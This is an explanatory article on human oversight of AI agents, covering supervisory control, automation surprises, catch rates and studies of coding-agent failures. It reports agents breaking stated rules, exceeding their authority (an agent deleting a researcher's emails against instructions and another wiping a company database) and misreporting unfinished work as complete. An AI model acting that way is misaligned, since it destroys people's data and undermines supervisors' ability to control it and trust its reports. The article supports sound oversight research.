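# Human Supervision of Autonomous AI Agents: Where It Fails and How to Keep People Informed of an Agent's Goals

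## What supervising an autonomous agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, over many steps, to pursue a goal set by a person. It may search a mailbox, edit a program or run commands on a computer, and each step depends on the result of the last. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions and leaves any action to the user, an agent acts for minutes or hours at a stretch. The person who remains answerable for the result is the agent's supervisor, whether they watch the work live, approve single actions or only review the output. Oversight is everything the supervisor does to direct the agent, notice its errors and correct them.

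Suppose a scientist tells an agent to clean up the files of a finished project. The folder holds drafts, scripts, three years of measurements and many near-copies. The agent lists the contents, compares files, deletes what it classes as duplicates, moves older material to an archive, updates the scripts that pointed to the old locations and reports that it has finished. It leaves a trace, which is a record of its steps, stated reasons and results. Depending on the settings, it may also stop before a deletion and show an approval prompt, which asks the scientist to allow or refuse that one action.

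Two of the files have the same name and almost the same content, but one contains corrections that a colleague typed in by hand. The agent deletes the corrected file and keeps the other. The scripts still run, and the agent reports in its summary that it removed 14 duplicates. This is a silent error, meaning one that triggers no warning, failed test or visible fault. The scientist never mentioned the corrections because nobody had thought that tidying could put them at risk. They can now be recovered only if the scientist notices the deletion while a backup still exists. The catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that a supervisor detects and stops or corrects.

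### Supervisory control

People supervised automatic machinery long before AI agents existed, and the standard account of that work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop about systems such as power plants and modern aircraft, in which a person directs a computer that controls the system from moment to moment. The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary.

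The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps. The first two are planning what the computer should do, including any subgoals, and instructing it by putting the plan into a form it can carry out. The supervisor then monitors the automatic operation, making small adjustments, and intervenes to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. The last step is learning from the experience to plan better next time. Feedback from monitoring leads to adjustments within moments, while interventions take longer to lead to new instructions and lessons take the longest to reach the next plan.

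The scientist with the untidy folder goes through the same cycle, perhaps without noticing. Planning may take ten seconds, and instructing may be one typed sentence. If the scientist then goes to lunch, they do no monitoring or intervening, and learning happens weeks later, when the colleague asks where the corrections went.

Sheridan and Hennessy did not expect a supervisor to see everything, because a complex system that acts partly by itself produces more events than one person can be aware of. Even a supervisor who had all the information might be unable to take it in. The supervisor also sees and acts only through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a good system would give the person only what a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form, and would draw attention to failures. They also observed that how much operators check a system depends on how trustworthy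 it seems to them, whatever its actual trustworthiness. When a system seems more trustworthy than it is, the result is complacency, which means that the operator checks it less than its real error rate warrants.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply Sheridan's five functions, which were made for power plants, to the phases of an AI agent's run. Planning and instructing belong to a specification phase before the agent starts, monitoring and intervening to the action phase, and learning to an inspection phase afterwards. They locate the difficulty in the action phase. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, triaging messages, drafting replies and declining requests, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every action, delegating saves her nothing. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she will miss harms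 that build up over many small actions until it is too late to prevent them. Baum and colleagues therefore want to shift the emphasis of oversight to the phases before and after the run, with conditions fixed in advance for when the agent must hand a matter back.

This argument is philosophical and has no measurements behind it, but the dilemma is real enough. It applies less neatly to irreversible actions. Inspecting the run afterward is little help once the agent has permanently deleted a file, so either the advance rules have to be right or someone has to be there at the moment of deletion.

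### What developers actually do

Software developers were among the first people to hand agents large amounts of professional work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all at Microsoft, asked 17 developers how they supervise agents. They held one-to-one video interviews of about an hour in July and August 2025. They chose people who used agents for their jobs at least weekly; 12 of the 17 used them daily, and most had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewers let the developers define oversight themselves, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work from the transcripts.

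Control set in advance covers the standing limits and instructions a developer gives an agent before assigning it any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly maintained a file of basic instructions about the code. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent operated, whatever they set.

In co-planning, the person and the agent draft or edit the plan together before the agent acts. Developers argued with the agent over proposed designs, broke big jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out, because an agent could miss unwritten requirements that a human colleague would infer, such as security or easy maintenance.

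The developers rarely did live monitoring, which means watching the agent at work and stepping in when necessary. Most did not try to read the agent's reasoning as it appeared, and relied instead on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small size of the tasks explains much of the lack of monitoring. In production work, the developers mostly delegated jobs that an agent could finish quickly, in about a minute or less by one account, so there was little to watch. Interviews do not measure how often the agents were wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the developers were complacent.

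The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of supervision. Some read and approved every line, particularly where new code had to fit into an old system. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a throwaway prototype. Reviewing was tiring because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially, and because each correction by the agent could change other parts and force them to reread all of it.

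They coped by treating a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and a quick skim as enough to reveal problems. All three shortcuts could fail together in the project folder, where "remove duplicates" is a sensible plan, the scripts still run, and a skim of the summary finds nothing odd.

The developers also tended to trust the agent in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. Dhanorkar and colleagues see such cases as signs of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. This may be slightly unfair to the developer, because he had little other evidence to consider.

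Seventeen interviews can establish that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company, where computing costs hardly mattered, and all the developers were describing their own habits. The researchers acknowledge that the interviewers' questions partly shaped the ordering in time, although the developers separated co-planning from live monitoring without prompting. The finding about monitoring may become outdated soonest because it comes from short tasks in mid-2025. A developer who can ignore an agent for one minute may not be able to do so when it runs for three hours.

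### Automation surprise

Airline pilots faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when flight computers took over much of the steering. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft, yet more than half of those with over a year's experience on it agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

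Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same statement to pilots of the Boeing 737-300, and about two thirds of the 135 who replied agreed. They had sent out 887 questionnaires, and pilots with an incident to report were probably more likely to answer, so the descriptions of incidents are more useful than the percentage. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off lower than planned, and the crew did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

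An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace these surprises to an earlier mismatch between what an aircraft's crew believes the automation is set up to do and its actual setup. Crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft did something unexpected rather than from their displays, which sometimes left too little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without a new instruction, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. An AI agent that works for twenty minutes from a one-sentence instruction is designed to act without new instructions, and its user may well have an incomplete understanding of it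 and too little feedback.

Building on Wiener's work, Woods and Sarter listed the questions that pilots asked about these incidents: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "What will it do next?" The pilots could see the aircraft's movements on the instruments and out of the window, but they didn't know what target the computer was steering towards. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a hierarchy of tasks in which the reason for a decision at one level lies at the level above. A pilot who asks why the aircraft is descending is therefore asking what goal the descent serves, and must know that goal to tell what the aircraft will do next.

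The agent in the project folder has just deleted a spreadsheet, and the deletion looks the same whether its working goal is to save disk space or to leave one authoritative copy of each dataset. If the goal is to save disk space, the large files of raw measurements are probably next. If the goal is to leave one authoritative copy, the raw measurements are safe but every near-copy is in danger.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show how dangerous it can be to lack the answers. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues examined the controls that tilt the aircraft's nose up or down. Pulling back on the control column stopped the autopilot if it was wrongly pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS, a different program that could also push the nose down. The pilots felt the same downward push either way, and the crew in the 2018 accident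 did not know that MCAS existed. Although the designers could predict the system completely, the pilots could not tell what it was doing or what it would do next.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their intent as well as their mode, function and output. Human-factors researchers use "transparency" for how much a system shows of its goals, reasons and expected results. A goal display is any part of an interface that shows the supervisor what an agent is currently trying to achieve. It is meant to support situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

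### The four steps of a catch

A supervisor can fail to catch an error in several ways. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists discovering that the computer has failed as a separate task between monitoring and intervening. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* puts diagnosing the problem in the same place. If we add the display as a first step, catching an error takes four steps: the interface shows the error, and the supervisor notices it, judges it correctly and acts in time.

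Any of these can go wrong in the project folder. The summary may give the number of deleted files but not their names. If the names appear, the one that matters may be two hundred lines down in the trace. A scientist who reads that line may see two identical file names and agree that the file was a duplicate. If the scientist does realise the mistake, the backup may already have expired.

Every step has to succeed, so the catch rate is the product of the four probabilities, each calculated only over the errors for which the previous steps succeeded. The figures below are illustrative rather than experimental, though researchers have since measured overall catch rates with real agents.

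| Step | Chance of success | Left out of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| The interface shows the error | 0.8 | 80 |
| The supervisor notices it | 0.4 | 32 |
| The supervisor judges it correctly | 0.8 | about 26 |
| The supervisor acts in time | 0.7 | about 18 |

The product, 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, is about 0.18. The supervisor in this example therefore misses about 82 errors in 100, despite correctly judging four out of five of the errors they notice. Even if the chance of success at every step were 0.9, about a third of errors would still get past.

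The catch rate also can't exceed the probability of the weakest step. With noticing at 0.4, perfect displays, perfect judgement and instant action would raise the catch rate only to 0.4. Perfecting the display alone would raise it from 0.18 to 0.22, while doubling the chance of noticing would double it. Noticing has the lowest figure here because attention tends to drift when people watch something that mostly works.

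A second check helps, but less than one might hope. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) describes the defences against pilots' mistakes as a series of imperfect filters, any of which may stop an error. Live monitoring and later review are two such filters. If each caught 18% of errors independently, together they would catch about 33%. But they are seldom independent when the same person reads the same trace both times, because someone who mistook a deletion for the removal of a duplicate during monitoring will probably make the same mistake in review.

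## How agents depart from what their users want

Developers often complain to a coding agent when it goes wrong, and the complaints stay in the session record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) uses these complaints to study what agents do that their users did not want. It covers 20,574 sessions of real work from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had either published their chat histories or agreed to public logging.

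A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. A second pass removed spurious ones, such as those where the agent's conduct had not bothered the developer, or where a task listed as undone could have been done outside the visible chat. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. Annotators also read 30 full sessions to see what the model had missed, and gave its coverage an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

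### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. The table gives each form's share of all episodes, then its share in two settings, the editor and the command line. In an editor, the developer works alongside the agent on the code. On the command line, the developer types requests into a text terminal and tends to hand over larger jobs.

| Form | Typical case | All | Editor | Command line |
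|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Ignores a request to keep a change small | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acts on the wrong reading of a request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported work | Claims success before checking | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty code | Writes code that fails its tests | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames the wrong part of the system for a fault | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
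| Overreach | Edits files when asked only for an explanation | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Failed command | Uses a command the system does not accept | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one form.

Developers objected to broken constraints about twice as often as to faulty code, and on the command line the ratio was nearly six to one. The command line itself may not explain all of that difference, because developers also used different agents there and gave them different tasks.

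Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Agents probably improved, but part of the fall may come from a shift towards the command line, where episodes were less than half as frequent per message. Broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes in both settings, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers of AI models can easily reward code that passes its tests, whereas respect for a user's stated wishes is harder to measure. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Episodes also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none.

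In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, and its next changes would have deleted the store again. The severity labels were the least reliable, matching the experts' judgement only 64% of the time. Still, when Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, lasting damage stayed below 2%.

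These figures cover only the departures that a developer noticed and objected to. A silent error produces no complaint, so the data would not include the scientist's lost corrections in the project folder, or a small bug that a developer fixed by hand without comment. The low rate of lasting damage is therefore reassuring only about errors that somebody caught. The study also cannot show what share of errors people catch, because it does not count the ones that everybody missed.

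The same selection affects the findings on how episodes ended. The chat showed a resolution in only 9% of cases, since developers seldom write to confirm that something now works. Of those resolutions, 91% came after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The 3% figure may understate how often agents correct themselves, because errors they repaired before anyone complained would mostly be missing from the data.

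### The request left a gap

Tang and colleagues also looked for the cause of each episode but could not determine it in 27% of cases. In another 11%, the agent had acted before finding out enough about the project. Most of the remaining causes fit one of three mechanisms: the request left a gap that the agent filled wrongly, the agent lost or ignored a stated rule, or the agent exceeded its authority. These causes are tentative, since the model's labels agreed with the experts' only 72% of the time.

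Gaps in the developer's request explain 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intent. In one, a developer asked whether a web page of popular images could be paginated. The agent built a page that loads more images as the reader scrolls down, and called this pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that there was no need to navigate by hand. The request could reasonably mean continuous scrolling or separate pages, and the developer wanted separate pages.

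The developer discovered the mismatch within a minute by trying the page. The request to clean up the project folder had a similar gap, because it didn't cover a colleague's corrections, but the agent's wrong guess there left no visible sign. When a request has such a gap, the supervisor has no rule to check the work against. They have to recognise from the result that they wanted something else, and they may never have thought about the question before.

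### The agent lost or ignored a rule

Agents sometimes break a rule even when the user has stated it. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of broken constraints to agents failing to follow a clear instruction. Agents kept asking for confirmation even after several reminders not to. One developer asked for a minimal database change, to allow empty values in a single column, and got a full migration procedure. Less often, agents followed their default habits instead of the developer's explicit preference, for example by adding checks for unusual cases to a script that was supposed to stay short.

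An agent can also lose a rule when it drops out of the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Loss of earlier context accounts for about 4% of all episodes, far fewer than failure to follow instructions. The real share could be higher, because a chat log records everything the developer typed but not necessarily how much of it was still in the context window. A supervisor can restore a lost rule by repeating it, but repetition may not help if the agent ignored a rule that was still in the window.

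Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost hundreds of emails in this way in February 2026. She works on making AI systems act as people intend. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reconstructs the events from her posts. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which messages to archive or delete in a small test inbox, and it had worked well. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files. She then asked for the same suggestions for her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She could easily have limited the agent then, but everything she had seen suggested it would wait.

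The real inbox was much larger, and its contents filled the context window. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing older text with a shorter version so that the agent could continue. By Yue's account, the shorter version left out her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a rule given in ordinary chat can be lost this way, whereas one in the agent's permanent memory file survives. Yue could have stopped the agent without losing anything between the compaction and the first deletion, but she seems to have learned that the rule was gone only when the deletions began.

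By then she was following events on her phone. PC Gamer reports that the screenshots show her writing "do not do that" and then several variations on "stop", while the agent carried on. OpenClaw would apparently have aborted the run if she had sent only the word "stop", but she did not know that, and few people would think to try it. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut down its processes.

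The evidence for this incident is Yue's own posts and screenshots, and accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central writes that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. In both accounts, Yue failed only at the last of the four steps of a catch, acting in time, because her messages didn't stop the agent and the control that did was in another room.

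Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the reply as "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", which fits poorly with the explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. But her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the agent's context window during the deletions.

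### The agent exceeded its authority

Asking an agent for one thing does not give it permission to do everything that might help with it. In one of Tang and colleagues' sessions, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the slide's format, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. No rule forbade the change, but the developer had asked only for an explanation.

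In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents overstep in this sense. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, started from 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions the user has not authorised. For example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

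Every task includes something that might lead an agent to exceed its authority, such as a vague instruction, an old permission that no longer applies, or an approved procedure that takes longer than an unapproved shortcut. In some tasks, as in Yue's case, there is so much ordinary material that an early detail about the limits gets lost. The agent can always complete the task without exceeding its authority, and the software never blocks an unauthorised action. A simulated user answers the agent's questions truthfully but never volunteers what the limits are.

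The researchers ran the tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether each run contained an unauthorised action, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The rate was almost the same among completed runs (19.1%), so finishing the task was no sign that an agent had stayed within its authority. Greater reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. On matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when their material contained malicious instructions. Supervisors who worry mainly about hackers are therefore focusing on the smaller problem, at least in the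 situations tested.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The agents chose when to ask, so this comparison does not show that asking prevented overstepping. In 68% of the overstepping runs that included a question to the user, the agent first asked only after it had taken an unauthorised action.

The 19.2% rate of overstepping that Zhang and colleagues report is best used to compare agents and situations, not to predict how often agents will overstep in ordinary work. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one goes too far, because they built every task around a situation known to cause overstepping, and such situations are presumably less common in ordinary work. Two other features of the design lowered the rate, however. The judge looked only for unauthorised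 actions listed in advance, and the five-minute limit on each run excluded problems that develop over hours.

The repeated runs may be more useful to a supervisor. The researchers gave 30 of the tasks to every combination three times, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If every run had carried the same independent risk of 19%, the figure would have been about 47%. So overstepping must be concentrated in particular situations, where an agent does it repeatedly, and absent from many others. Good behaviour on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on another, as Yue found when she moved from the test inbox to the real one.

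In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relies on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, so the company could expect it to ask before taking any.

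The agent found a mismatch in some login credentials and, without asking first, deleted the volume that held the database, apparently to fix the mismatch. This took nine seconds. Mallett does not say whether anyone was watching, but a person would have had little chance to see the command, understand it and interrupt it in that time. The company recovered the data two days later, after a 30-hour outage in which its customers lost access to their bookings.

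When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". It had ignored a rule and exceeded its authority, and it would have exceeded its authority even if the rule had not existed. Yue had perhaps a minute or two to send a message that would have saved most of her emails. PocketOS's last realistic chance to prevent its loss came before the run, when the company could still have withheld the access that made deletion possible.

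### The agent misreported its work

Earlier agents mostly reported too little. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with an agent to plan trips, analyse data or write literature reviews. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the person and the agent could both edit the shared work at any time. Three of the researchers then read all 150 sessions and marked the agent's failures using a list of 26 types.

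They found communication failures in 65% of sessions. In 33% the agent gave no progress updates or did not say it had finished, in 29% it did not announce or confirm its actions beforehand, and in 14% it summarised its actions inadequately. In 40% of sessions they found failures of situational awareness, which here means the agent's grasp of the task and the conversation, not the supervisor's. For example, the agent asked again for information it already had or took a critical step without approval.

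Shao and colleagues read whole sessions, so unlike Tang and colleagues, they could count failures that the user never mentioned. Their percentages refer to sessions rather than complaints, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The later work adds evidence from people's everyday programming, where the agents could do real damage. It also shows that agents now often supply the report that was missing in 2024 but get it wrong, a problem that the list of 26 types barely covers.

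In one of Tang and colleagues' sessions, a developer did what a careful supervisor should and asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything and that all ten tasks were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed at once because the database lacked a required column.

In most misreports, the agent presented partial or unchecked work as finished. In 28% of them, it also broke a constraint, reporting that it had met a developer's condition when evidence in the chat showed otherwise. For almost half of all misreports, the researchers could not tell from the chat what had gone wrong. Readers of such a log can rarely tell whether the agent misread the result of a check or never ran one.

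False reports are a particular problem for supervisors who review work only at the end, as most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. Such a supervisor would have a reason to check the work if a report were missing, but may take a confident false report as a sign that checking is unnecessary and never read the trace that would have shown the error.

Misreports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but the growth is not statistically significant within either setting alone. Misreports are more common on the command line, which developers used more towards the end of the period, so the growth may be due as much to changes in how people use agents as to changes in the agents themselves.

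## How often supervisors catch an agent's errors

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need a full list of the errors, including those nobody complained about. The surest way to get one is to plant the errors and count how many of them people find. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and the catch rates ranged from less than 10% to about 80%.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

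Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment and explains why the company was replacing most approval prompts in its coding agent with an automated classifier. This model assesses each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

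Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way, so any doubts about it have to be about how the test was set up.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the other numbers in this table.

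| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, or about 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, which raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Having a person review every action in addition to such a check therefore adds very little. The person might add more if the check sent them only a few doubtful actions, since they could think longer about each one, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

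The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so some of the drop could reflect differences between people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

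People would probably do somewhat better on their own projects. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the experiment also made the error easier to catch, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. A prompt to delete the scientist's corrected spreadsheet would have looked like all the other prompts to delete duplicates. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

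The 89% figure also needs some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, on the kind of command it had built the check to block. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the check blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, so the check evidently lets most work through. That doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

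In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the main point that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

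The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with sessions that used the automated check. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, deleting rows from a business's live database scored 7. Unrequested harm of at least that severity occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

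This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions weren't randomly assigned to an approval mode. People who keep manual approval may work on riskier systems or have less experience with agents. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, and differences in what gets flagged in each mode could create or hide a gap. Because they leave out harmful actions that users stopped, they don't measure how often users catch errors either. But the comparison does show that people let serious errors through when the work is their own, which the experiment alone could not show.

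### Silent errors in finished code

Anthropic's testers had to judge a single command in the middle of other work, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people a finished piece of code and a way to test it. Researchers from the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab studied 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, for tasks such as merging overlapping class times or totalling a member's charges.

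For each participant, the agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with a silent error in two, and code with a visible failure in two. The software ran basic tests, and participants could not hand over their work until it passed them. Participants had to deal with the visible failures, because these made the code fail the tests and came with a comment that identified the fault. The tests did not catch the silent errors, but the researchers had warned everyone at the start that the tests covered only basic functionality and that code could pass without meeting every requirement.

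Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the error, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped participants catch the errors they missed. Participants who caught an error spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, which would fit with stopping to read and think. Data from sensors in participants' glasses and watches didn't reliably predict whether they were about to miss an error.

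Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the error they caught. People's sense that they have checked less carefully than usual may therefore be worth acting on, even if their confidence in the result is not.

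Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got in checking each silent error.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Why the others stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code contained a silent error | 71 | |
| Participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the pass alone |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Participant produced evidence of the error | 35 | 5 looked for a different fault |
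| Participant recognised the error | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Participant fixed the error | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Two more participants fixed an error without a check aimed at a specific risk, which brings the total to 28.

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work, would probably not have revealed the error. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not have revealed it either. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero, and would then only have had to realise that this was wrong.

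More than half of the misses came from people who checked without looking for anything in particular, and another nine came after the evidence was already on the screen. Very few came from people who did no checking, so a reminder to check the agent's work would have done little for most of the people who missed errors.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first-round solutions had performed before starting the second. Their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, although the share who checked beyond the required tests stayed at about 92%. They improved most clearly at recognising the error. Feedback may have helped, or people may have got used to the tasks.

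A visible failure seems to have made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This result calls for caution because only six people contributed to the lower figure, and the overall catch rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

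The overall rate of 39% may overstate how often supervisors catch errors in practice. The agent was wrong in four tasks out of six, far more often than most people would tolerate in a tool they use for work, and the feedback between rounds made some participants wary. One suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the later tasks more thoroughly. However, the participants had little to lose, and another said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious.

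### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Agents that operate a screen face an additional problem, which is that some websites are designed to mislead their visitors. A site might tick a box in advance to share the visitor's data, or make an optional registration look compulsory. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites with one of these designs on each. (The lead author is not the Tang who led the study of coding complaints.)

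The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight. The agent was OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types on web pages much as a person would. To keep its behaviour the same for everyone, the researchers showed recordings of it at work. Participants could pause a recording, let it play to show they approved, or skip the rest to show they disagreed. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

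People supervising Operator did better than people working alone on ten of the websites, the same on four and worse on two. With the box ticked in advance, for example, 80% of those supervising avoided the trick, compared with 33% of those working alone. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but that count includes the four ties.

These figures give too much credit to the supervisors. When the researchers had tested Operator without supervision, it had avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the 11, a supervisor could succeed by leaving the agent alone. The other five are a better test of the person:

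| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
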